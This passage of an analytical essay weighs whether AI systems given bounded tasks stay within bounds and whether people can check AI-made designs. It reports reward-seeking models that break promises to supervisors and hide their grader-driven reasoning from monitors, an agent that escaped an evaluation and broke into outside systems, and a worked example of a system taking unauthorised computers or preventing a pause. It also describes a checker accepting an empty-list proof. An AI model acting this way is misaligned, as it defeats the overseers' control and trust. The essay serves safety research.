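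A better procedure can recover much of the loss. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of 70 clinicians in which the doctor and the AI each formed an opinion, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the teams' scores.

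People also sometimes give up correct answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 dermatology physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% after seeing an AI's answers and sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. Keeping those 23 would have raised their accuracy to 85.7%.

Written cases make the AI look better than it would on a ward, because somebody has already examined the patient and written down what matters. A doctor on the ward can notice things that never reach the model. Similarly, a chemist may know that one of her suppliers is unreliable, so her advice could improve a plan even if the system is far better at chemistry.

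Output can also rise sharply when people approve every case. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists still interpreted the scans, over 100,000 in all, yet each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled and patient mortality did not change. Other changes at the hospitals may explain part of this. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, which could reflect either well-placed trust or less careful checking.

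#### Chess

Chess suggests that human guidance may stop helping as AI improves. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat programs playing alone. Programs became much stronger after DeepMind's AlphaZero, and no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since. Barak and Edelman presume that the human player would now be superfluous. The lack of tournaments is only indirect evidence, but it fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that adding a person no longer helps once the AI is clearly better.

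However, the rules of chess define winning, whereas somebody has to decide whether an enzyme's by-products are acceptable, and a model's skill at chemistry doesn't settle that. A person therefore seems to add most when she sets the goal, supplies information the system lacks, or does the parts of the work she is better at. She is most likely to make the result worse when the system is better at the task and she has the last word on every case. She may still want the last word for legal, ethical or safety reasons, though how much it helps safety depends on whether she can catch the errors that matter.

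### Do people lose much by keeping the strategy?

Barak and Edelman wrote their essay in the GPT-3 era to dispute the idea that AI systems would inevitably take control from people. They argue that people lose little if they keep making long-term decisions themselves, because AI's advantage is greatest for short-term goals.

Barak and Edelman define short-term goals broadly, including writing software to a set of requirements, designing a bridge and even driving a car, because people can judge the result on its own merits. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over a decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has played out. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. This is a fairer comparison than AI against unaided people, and they doubt that the all-AI firm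 would have much of an advantage.

One reason is that the world is hard to predict. Far enough ahead, the best weather model does no better than a simple average, and Barak and Edelman think the same is true of business and politics. They also cite Swedish army tests, on which the chief executives of large companies averaged 6.7 and doctors 7.4, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that companies would choose cleverer leaders if processing information quickly were the key to leadership. But people's scores cover a narrow range, so this is weak evidence about systems far outside it.

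Better forecasting can extend the limit, though perhaps not very far. Google DeepMind's hurricane model gained about a day of lead time over earlier models, which helps with an evacuation but would not help much with a ten-year plan. One reader of the essay objected that Barak and Edelman have to show that no long-range strategy offers a large advantage, while an AI needs to find only one that does.

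They also argue that long-term planning is hard to train. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt. About 37% of attempts would survive 100 steps, but only about 0.004% would survive 1,000, so the system would rarely get a useful signal.

Agents have since become much better at long tasks. Google (2026) describes teams of agents that work for hours or days and have solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The Bun project ran for 11 days. These examples weaken the argument that long tasks are too hard to learn.

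It is less damaging to the argument about strategy, because a long task can still have a short-term goal in Barak and Edelman's sense. Translating Bun was a huge job, but the agents could measure their progress almost throughout. They worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. Cogentic also recorded each intermediate result that passed its checks, so later attempts could build on it. A chief executive who enters a new market may get no such feedback for years.

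OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is closer to the kind of strategy Barak and Edelman doubted, because there was little sign that the approach would work until the model had completed it. But mathematicians could check the finished proof before relying on it, whereas a company has to follow a ten-year strategy to find out whether it was right.

Barak and Edelman don't consider speed. An AI chief executive that can predict no further ahead than a human could still revise the plan every hour, and by Amdahl's law this advantage grows as the rest of the company gets faster. At a software company that can rebuild its main product in 11 days, a leadership team that meets once a quarter might be the slowest part of the business, and competitors would have a reason to do without such a team. At a drug company waiting three years for trial results, quarterly meetings would cause little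 delay.

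## Whether systems given bounded tasks stay within bounds

The simplest way to save the chemist's time is to give a system a whole job, with a deadline and a budget, and leave it alone until it finishes. Sumner nearly did this when 64 copies of Claude translated Bun, though he had to step in when some of them interfered with each other or hid compiler errors. The chemist can safely do the same only if the system works with the resources she gave it and doesn't try to acquire more. Drexler thinks that bounding the task does most of what is needed to ensure this. Other safety researchers think that even a small task can give a capable system a reason to exceed its bounds.

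### Instrumental convergence and its conditions

That worry comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom (2012) put into its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He discusses five things that many intelligent agents would have reason to pursue, almost whatever their final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and getting more resources. An agent that calculates digits of pi has a reason to stop people switching it off, even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it will calculate more digits if it stays on.

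The thesis applies only if the agent's goal extends some way into the future, because otherwise survival would not help achieve it. The agent must also be able to recognise that a resource would be useful and to get it easily. Bostrom accepts that an agent may not find it worth gathering more raw materials if it lacks the technology to turn them into something useful, and that rivals may already hold whatever is worth having.

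Some goals don't fit the pattern. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent that only wants to bring you milk as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or hoarding resources would make you wait longer. Gallow also worked out how an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to behave, and found weaker tendencies than Bostrom described. Such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. In some situations, but not all, that means gathering resources.

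An agent may also have a good reason to do something and still not do it. The thesis is about what it would be rational for an agent to do. A system made up of many separate habits might be very good at chemistry without ever recognizing that the idle computers next door could help with its work.

Drexler accepts the instrumental convergence thesis only for unbounded goals. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that finishing an assignment on time and within budget is not an open-ended objective, and that doing it well means using fewer resources. His 2019 report also argues from the orthogonality thesis that if any level of intelligence can serve any goal, a superintelligent system can serve a goal for which survival and extra resources have no value.

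This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence alone produces a drive for power, but it shows only that goals that don't produce this drive are possible. Whether an ordinary instruction with a deadline is such a goal depends on how the system weighs its options.

### A design by Friday

Suppose the chemist asks for an enzyme design by Friday. With the computers she has allotted, the system will succeed with probability 0.99. The same network has some idle computers that it has no permission to use, and with those it would succeed with probability 0.999. If the system ranks its plans purely by their chance of success, and a success is worth 1, then taking the extra computers is worth

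0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009.

That isn't much, but there is nothing on the other side of the scale, so the top-ranked plan takes them.

The incentive disappears if unauthorised use costs the system more than 0.009, or if the system accepts 0.99 as enough. The details of either rule matter a good deal, though:

| How the system ranks its plans | Net value of taking the computers |
|---|---|
| Only success counts | +0.009 |
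| Unauthorised use always costs 0.02 | −0.011 |
| Unauthorised use costs 0.02, but people notice it one time in ten | +0.007 |
| Any plan with at least a 0.99 chance is good enough | No reason for or against |

A penalty that applies only when somebody notices has to be much larger than one that always applies. If the system expects a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 0.09. At one in a thousand, it has to exceed 9, or nine times the value of the whole job.

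Accepting 0.99 has a different weakness. It removes the reason to take the computers but doesn't discourage taking them, so a system that picks at random among good-enough plans will sometimes pick one that takes them. The chemist would probably want both rules, an acceptable level of success and a penalty for using anything she hasn't allotted.

Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote about an agent with the apparently modest goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to check that there really are 32, as long as checking carries no penalty. In the Friday example, a second batch of computers might raise the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, which is worth 0.0009, and a third might add 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the system has no reason to stop unless each batch carries a penalty. Even a small penalty is enough. At 0.0005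 per batch, the system takes two batches and leaves the third.

The same arithmetic applies to interruptions. If half of the 1% chance of failure comes from the possibility that the chemist will pause the job on Thursday, then preventing the pause is worth 0.005, even though the system places no value on its own survival.

If the deadline means that only the state of the design on Friday counts, later results have no value to the system, so it has no reason to spend months gaining influence. But a deadline alone is not a bound, because it doesn't restrict what the system does before Friday.

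Drexler's services also have budgets, and he would have developers reward low costs. In principle, that makes the computers too expensive to take, as in the second row of the table. This incentive works only if the accounts cover everything the system could use. If developers charge the project only for the computing it buys, using another department's idle machines adds nothing to its costs.

### What training does to the incentives

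Developers usually train a model by rewarding some behaviour and not other behaviour, rather than by writing down a formula for ranking its plans, so they have to find out afterwards what it learned. It may have learned to do the job as the user intends, or it may have learned to do whatever scores well with the grader, the automated process that marks its work. Researchers call a model that learned the latter a reward-seeker.

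A model that seeks the grader's reward and a model that tries to do what people want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what people want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model could either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to get the task done. A model that ignores the grader should not become more willing to break promises when trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task.

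Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

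The same trend appeared in harmless matters of coding style, such as whether a model writes a for-loop or a more compact equivalent. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly chose the style the grader preferred as training went on. When the documents instead described a conflict between the preferences of users and the leadership, with no grader involved, the gap between how often the models followed each changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

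Højmark and colleagues chose not to put the grader's preferences in the prompt, though that would have been much easier, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt, or recognise a test and act accordingly. In one transcript they show, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code the users would want.

In terms of the Friday example, the promise was a bound on how the model could do its job, and the late version mostly kept it only when it had learned that the grader would reward doing so. That is partly good news for Drexler. If the graders reward staying within budget and measure spending properly, a reward-seeking model should stay within budget. But it may overspend when it expects that nobody is measuring, which is also when the chemist most needs the bound to hold.

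Reward-seeking would also be hard to remove. Developers could penalise a model in tests for taking computers it isn't authorised to use, but the model might learn only that graders dislike this in similar tests. Reading the model's written reasoning catches only some of this behaviour. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, the two o3 versions mentioned graders in 30–32% of their transcripts but acted to satisfy them in 39–42%, so they sometimes did so without writing any reasoning that a monitor could have caught.

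#### Why varied training might make it worse

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why a tendency to work out what earns reward, and then do it, might spread. Training strengthens a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it strengthened, and this tendency leads to such behaviour almost by definition.

Task variety matters because most habits are useful for only some tasks. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 tasks. If there are ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with one kind is useful about 1,000 times. If there are 1,000 kinds, it is useful about ten times. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will reward, could be useful in all 10,000 tasks either way, so its advantage over other habits grows as the tasks become more varied. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to show that, with enough variety,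 reward-seeking can dominate by the end of training however unlikely it is at first.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns such arguments into a measurable, testable framework. It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The argument from variety depends on reward-seeking carrying over between kinds of task. If a model learns to please the grader in programming but doesn't do so in chemistry, the advantage disappears.

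In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the o3 finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not appear. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 probably went through far less reinforcement learning than o3, so it doesn't refute Højmark and colleagues. It does suggest that rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't automatically make it seek reward.

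A model's training rewards also seem to matter. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a copy of it that had learned to cheat on programming tests. On average, the original model's behaviour shifted by 33 percentage points towards what it had learned the grader preferred, while the cheating copy's shifted by 86. Developers who close loopholes in their graders may therefore get better behaviour in other areas.

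This somewhat favours narrow systems. A model trained only to predict acid tolerance has one kind of task, so it gains no advantage from a strategy that works across all kinds. Bengio's consequence-invariant training would address the problem in a general predictor by never rewarding it for the effects of its answers. But developers train general agents on varied tasks because that makes them useful, and they are unlikely to stop.

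### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Laboratory tests can exaggerate a problem because researchers design them to bring it out. OpenAI's 2026 disclosures show that agents also exceed their bounds outside such tests. In some cases, an agent treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had intended.

The best-known incident occurred in July. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence*, an OpenAI agent left a supposedly isolated evaluation of its computer-security skills and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed some of the usual restrictions to see what the models could do. Brinsa adds that the models were taking part in the evaluation and had not developed a political agenda of their own.

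That detail matters for Drexler's argument because the evaluation was a bounded task by most standards. Someone had set it and would score it, and it would end. An agent can cause trouble far outside its task without having an open-ended goal. A hard task, a persistent agent, and a flawed barrier may be enough. The agent's motive is less certain. It might have been seeking a better score or have misjudged where the exercise stopped, and which one it was can't always be determined from a record of its actions.

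We also can't infer much from these incidents about how often agents exceed their bounds. Ten known cases could come from ten thousand tasks or from ten billion, and companies find only the cases they look for. The July agent ran under relaxed restrictions, so it is a poor guide to how an ordinary product would behave. But an agent that can do as much damage as a skilled intruder is dangerous even if it rarely exceeds its bounds.

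The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that giving a general model a bounded task does not reliably bound what the model does. It provides almost no information about systems like AlphaFold or the chemist's protein model, which have no network access, no knowledge of computer security, and probably no representation of a grader. These systems can fail in other ways. If the chemist searches for the sequences that score highest on a model of acid tolerance, she may get sequences that score well because of the model's errors and produce proteins that fall apart in acid. That mistake would waste a batch of DNA but have no effect outside the laboratory.

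### Removing the ability to exceed the bounds

Mateusz would rely less on a system's incentives and more on limits to what it can do. Developers have several ways to set such limits, and researchers have recently tested most of them.

#### Filtering the training data

Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents on the subject before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

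The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects, the usual test for harm from filtering. They may be less useful on related subjects, because a vaccine researcher may need some of what the filter removed.

The models could also use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. This is a problem for Mateusz's laboratory assistant, whose job includes browsing the internet and reading the drug literature. Developers could block some sites, but the limit would then depend on permissions again.

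Filtering works best for specialised knowledge that appears in relatively few documents, and most of the abilities an agent needs to escape its bounds don't depend on such knowledge. An agent gets out of a test environment by programming and finding faults, which are skills its developers worked hard to give it. Persuasion would be even harder to filter out, because people persuade each other in novels, emails, court transcripts and nearly every other kind of text.

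#### Removing knowledge afterwards

Filtering requires developers to decide, before an expensive training run, what to leave out. Unlearning methods work on a finished model, typically by training it further so that it gives useless answers on the forbidden subject without changing its answers on other subjects.

The danger with unlearning is that the model may keep the knowledge and only stop showing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this by teaching a model some of the facts it had supposedly forgotten, then asking about others that nobody could work out from the first set. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on those other facts. It can't have learned them from the retraining, so it must have kept them through the unlearning.

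*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a more promising method. It applies ordinary unlearning to a model, damages a copy of that model by adding random noise to its parameters, and then trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Because the copy learns only from those outputs, knowledge that the unlearned model retains but doesn't reveal mostly isn't passed on. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% of the computing to produce.

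That saving is modest, because 60% of the cost of retraining a leading model would still be very large, and a company would have to pay it each time it wanted to remove something else. Adding less noise lowers the cost but leaves more of the knowledge recoverable.

#### Building a narrow system

Developers can also build a system that cannot do anything outside its field. Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reads and writes DNA sequences. Its training data contained no human language, so no prompt will get it to persuade or deceive someone in conversation.

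Evo 2's developers added a second limit within its field by leaving viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. Because anyone can download and modify the model, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested how well that limit would last by training it further on sequences from 110 of the missing viruses. The model became better at predicting sequences from viruses it still hadn't seen, but it scored only 0.6 on one test of a more worrying ability, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

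The experiment partly reversed the limit on what Evo 2 could do within biology, but it did not give the model the ability to persuade people or break into computers. Narrow design looks like the strongest protection available against the danger that worries Bostrom and Aguirre most, a system that people can't control. It protects much less against someone determined to misuse a copy of the model.

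It also limits the model's usefulness the most. Such a model can't even read a paper that contradicts its predictions. If the chemist connects it to a general agent that can, her system as a whole is no longer narrow, even though the model still is.

#### Restricting permissions

Most companies that use general agents restrict the agents' actions without reducing their abilities. The basic rule is to give an agent access only to what its current task requires, and to have ordinary software enforce this limit so that it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

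*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests a strict version called CaMeL. It uses two language models. One is given only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, while the other reads emails and web pages but can't use tools. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a written rule, such as one against sending a private file to a stranger.

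On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantee in force, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. The protected agent therefore completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks. That reduction seems acceptable for office work, but it might be larger for research, where an agent often can't know what to do next until it has read something.

Debenedetti and colleagues were defending against outsiders who plant instructions in a web page or an email. The same software should also stop an agent that exceeds its bounds on its own, because it checks the agent's actions whatever the motive. But somebody has to think of the rules, and the software has to be free of exploitable flaws. The July agent got out through a flaw that nobody had known about. Permissions are easy to set up and change, and are probably the right tool for today's ordinary agents.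 They become less reliable as agents get better than people at finding such flaws.

### Bounded parts, unbounded whole

Even if the chemist has chosen her limits well and every component of her system stays within them, the system as a whole might not be bounded.

A recycling plant now uses her enzyme, and she wants to keep the plant's output up. One service reads the sensors and predicts tomorrow's output. A second ranks possible changes by how much they would raise it. A third buys what the top-ranked change requires, with a limit of $200 per job. A scheduler, only a few lines of code, restarts all three every hour. None of the services runs for more than a few minutes or remembers the last run, and each has a task that Drexler would call bounded.

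The philosopher Christian List, who writes about whether companies and states can be agents, counts something as an agent if it represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on the two together. The forecasting service supplies the picture of how things are, the ranking service supplies the preferences, and the purchasing service supplies the ability to act. Together they pursue high output with no end date, and can spend $200 an hour, or about $1.75 million a year.

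The incentives in the Friday example can then reappear in the loop as a whole. Output falls whenever the operators stop the plant, so changes that make stoppages rarer or harder will rank well. A reasonable ranking, a reasonable purchase limit and a scheduler would together produce a system that resists interruption, though nobody designed it to.

Drexler's 2019 report warns against assuming that a group of AI systems must amount to a single agent. The members may compete or criticise each other, and there is no standard way to combine their aims. He is right that a group needn't be an agent, but competition among its members doesn't prevent it from being one. A company's departments compete for budgets, and the company still pursues profit. His conditions for preventing collusion don't help here, because the plant's services are each doing exactly their own job, not colluding.

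Permissions that are safe separately can become unsafe when services work together. Suppose one service can read confidential files but has no network connection, and another can send emails but has no access to the files. If the first writes a summary that the second includes in a report to a supplier, confidential information can leak even though neither service could have leaked it alone. There are soon too many such combinations to check, since 20 services can form 6,840 different chains of three.

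Dividing a task into steps can also hide its purpose. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent may refuse a harmful request made directly but carry out the same action as one step of a longer task whose purpose is disguised.

The whole system needs limits as well as its parts. Hyland and colleagues would bound the coordinator, but the plant has no coordinator capable enough to seem dangerous, so the limits have to apply to the loop itself. The chemist could give the loop an end date, a cap on total spending, and a list of things it may never change, such as the emergency stop. With a cap of $20,000, the loop would stop after 100 hours at its maximum spending rate of $200 an hour, or just over four days. She would then review what it had bought and decide whether to let it continue. The loop would become unbounded again if she routinely renewed the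 cap without this review.

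## Whether people can check designs they could not have made

The chemist's reviews of the recycling plant, her choices among an agency's plans, and her approvals of experiments protect people only if she can tell a good proposal from a bad one. She will often be judging designs she couldn't have produced herself, which is partly why she uses AI.

### When checking is easier than designing

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Someone looking for the two prime factors of 1,022,117 by trying every prime in order will fail 168 times before reaching 1,009, but anyone can check that 1,009 × 1,013 is right with one multiplication. Similarly, the chemist could not have written down the sequence of an enzyme that breaks down PET at 60 °C, but she can put the enzyme in a warm tank with some of the plastic and measure what happens.

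Formal proofs are an extreme case, because a program such as Lean can do the checking. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean to prove that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and experts needed months to verify it. With the Lean proof, people only have to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on, not the 13 million lines.

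Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects AI to write more and more software together with proofs that the software works.

Many important designs have no such check. A drug may cause harm that appears only in the long run or, as Mateusz notes, only in kinds of patients the trial left out. Starting in the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, which examining the women could not have revealed.

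Rare harms are also easy to miss. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including even one such case. Researchers would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance.

Economic policies are harder still to check. A government can't run the same country twice, once with a new tax and once without it, and people disagree about which results would count as success. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes a milder version of this second problem in software. Engineers can state precisely what a database should do, but they have no formula for a good user interface.

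A general agent would face these difficulties too. It would have to wait 20 years to learn what a drug does after 20 years, unless it could predict the effects. If it could, it might choose better drugs than the chemist does, but she would have to trust a prediction she couldn't check.

### Correct proofs of incomplete specifications

Even when a computer can check a design, it checks only what somebody has specified. Suppose the chemist wants a program that sorts numbers but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. Given 5, 3, 5, 2, the program should return 2, 3, 5, 5. But an AI could correctly prove that a program that always returns an empty list meets her specification, because an empty list has no items out of order.

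She can close the gap by also requiring the output to contain exactly the items in the input, each the same number of times. If she didn't require the same number of times, the program could still return 2, 3, 5.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests how well AI writes programs together with proofs, includes a real case of this. The task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification did mention the input, but it required that a number be in the output if and only if it was in the input and appeared in the output exactly once. An empty output meets this requirement for any input, because both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every number. A language model returned the empty list, and the checker accepted it.

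A general system's understanding of what people mean doesn't prevent this. The model had presumably learned what sorting means, but it could pass the check without using what it had learned.

One test with a known answer would have caught the empty list. It is less clear who would notice a similar gap in a design with thousands of requirements. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) points out that a checker can accept a proof that isn't tied to the intended specification, and that even the intended specification may not capture what people wanted. Software can help check that the proof is tied to the specification, but somebody has to judge whether the specification is right.

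Researchers can estimate how much a specification rules out by making small changes to a working program and counting how many of the altered versions fail the check. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a program that switches letters between lower and upper case. An AI-written specification required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so it allowed "q" to become "A" and didn't restrict what happened to any other character. It scored 0.36, compared with 0.94 for an exact specification. A specification that required nothing scored 0.09, because one altered program failed for an unrelated reason. People can use the score to spot a weak specification, but not to work out what to add.

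AI can also write the specification, but it may copy the program's mistakes into it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), researchers gave models incorrect programs along with descriptions of what the programs should do. When a model's specification accepted an incorrect program, the usual reason was that the program had misled the model, which explained 82% of such cases for GPT-5.5. Developers might avoid some of these errors by having the model write the specification before it sees the program.

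Other gaps are harder to spot. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a system that translates mathematics into Lean. Researchers gave it the false claim that if 3*ˣ* = 5, then 3*ˣ*⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system made *x* a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3*ˣ* = 5. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that specialises in formal verification, also cite an agent that produced valid Lean for 89.5% of a set of graduate-level statements but kept the intended meaning in only 60.5%.

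People can still do much of this checking, because the specification is usually far shorter than the proof. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. A full cryptographic protocol can require them to read a thousand lines of Lean, but they found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

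AI can help find the unwritten rules too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find where software breaks rules its developers never wrote down, and the simplest methods worked best.

### What AI proved about software in 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic and Theorem, a company that develops verification methods, started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether any make it crash.

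Claude turned these tests into proofs that the compiled test programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs covered 239 tests and the work took a few weeks. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

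Claude did not prove that the libraries produce correct results. A sorting program that always returns an empty list could pass because it never crashes. The guarantee also covers only the parts of each library that the tests run, and it assumes a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. It does not cover programs that do several things at once, code that loads while a program is running, or faulty hardware.

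Earlier proofs took far more human work. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls a computer's hardware. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. A few weeks for 123 libraries is a large improvement, but the two projects proved different things. As Tolmach and Klaus explain, the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires on every input, and experts spent years writing that specification.

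Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) is closer to seL4 in ambition. It proves security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages. People guided an agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof on their own. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. At 100 lines an hour, an expert could read those lines in 260 hours, while the proofs would take more than 30 working years.

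The bounded route worked very well in that example. People approved a specification, AI did work that no person could have done in the time, and a simple program checked the result. But a company could also require a general agent to supply proofs with any software it writes, so the method favours tasks with good specifications more than it favours either route.

Whether people can keep up also depends on how often they need a new specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that human review will keep growing with the amount of code unless one specification covers a whole class of tasks. "Never crash" is one, because it means much the same for every program. Signal's secrecy properties are more specialised, and experts would have to start again for a different kind of product.

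The description of the machine needs checking too. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete program on x86, a family of processors much more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model. Engineers designed both kinds of processor and wrote down how they should behave, but nobody has written such a specification for a natural system such as a river.

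### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to AI systems that act in the physical world. Aguirre draws on the same line of work in *Keep The Future Human* when he asks for proofs that, for example, people can shut a system down. In March 2025 he thought such proofs were possible only for short programs and simple properties.

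The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world behaves as modelled, the system will meet the specification, or at least gives a reliable upper limit on the chance that it won't.

Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't give enough confidence, because testers may miss a serious fault and a capable system may recognise that it is being tested. They point out that people evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

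Suppose an AI system controls the heater on the chemist's enzyme tank, and the specification forbids temperatures above 70 °C. The world model assumes that the tank warms by at most 2 °C a minute and that the heater takes at most three minutes to switch off. If the controller always starts switching it off at 60 °C, the tank can't get hotter than

60 + (3 × 2) = 66 °C.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such a proof doesn't need a complete model of the physical world, in reply to the obvious objection that nobody can model the world well enough for the proof to mean much. They say the model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and can exaggerate them where people are unsure. The chemist may never have seen the tank warm by more than 1 °C a minute, but the proof allows for twice that.

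Engineers already rely on imperfect models in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of how bridges behave eventually cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

This reply works well for the tank, but it has two limits. If a contaminant sets off a reaction that warms the tank by 5 °C a minute, the temperature could reach 75 °C. The proof would still be valid, but only for a tank that warms more slowly. The chemist could allow for faster warming, but too much caution makes the system useless. If the model allowed for 20 °C a minute, the controller would have to switch the heater off at 10 °C, which is colder than the room.

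A general agent makes both problems much worse. A world model for the river project would have to cover how contractors, inspectors and fish might respond to whatever the agent did. If the model exaggerated every uncertain effect, it would predict possible harm from almost any email, and the verifier could approve very little. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define formally, and a general agent has more ways to cause it. They developed their approach largely with highly autonomous and general systems in mind, but it seems much easier to apply to bounded ones.

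Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to develop tools for this approach. But the large proofs that Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced in 2026 are about software, where the "world" is mostly a processor and an operating system.

Mateusz suggests a less ambitious version for an AI surgeon. The AI would try out its plan on a digital model of the patient, identify the assumptions the plan depends on, and test those carefully during the operation. When it was very uncertain and a mistake could be disastrous, it would leave the decision to a human surgeon. This gives people a way to find out that the model is wrong before the patient dies, although it offers no proof.

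### Reviewing 100,000 designs

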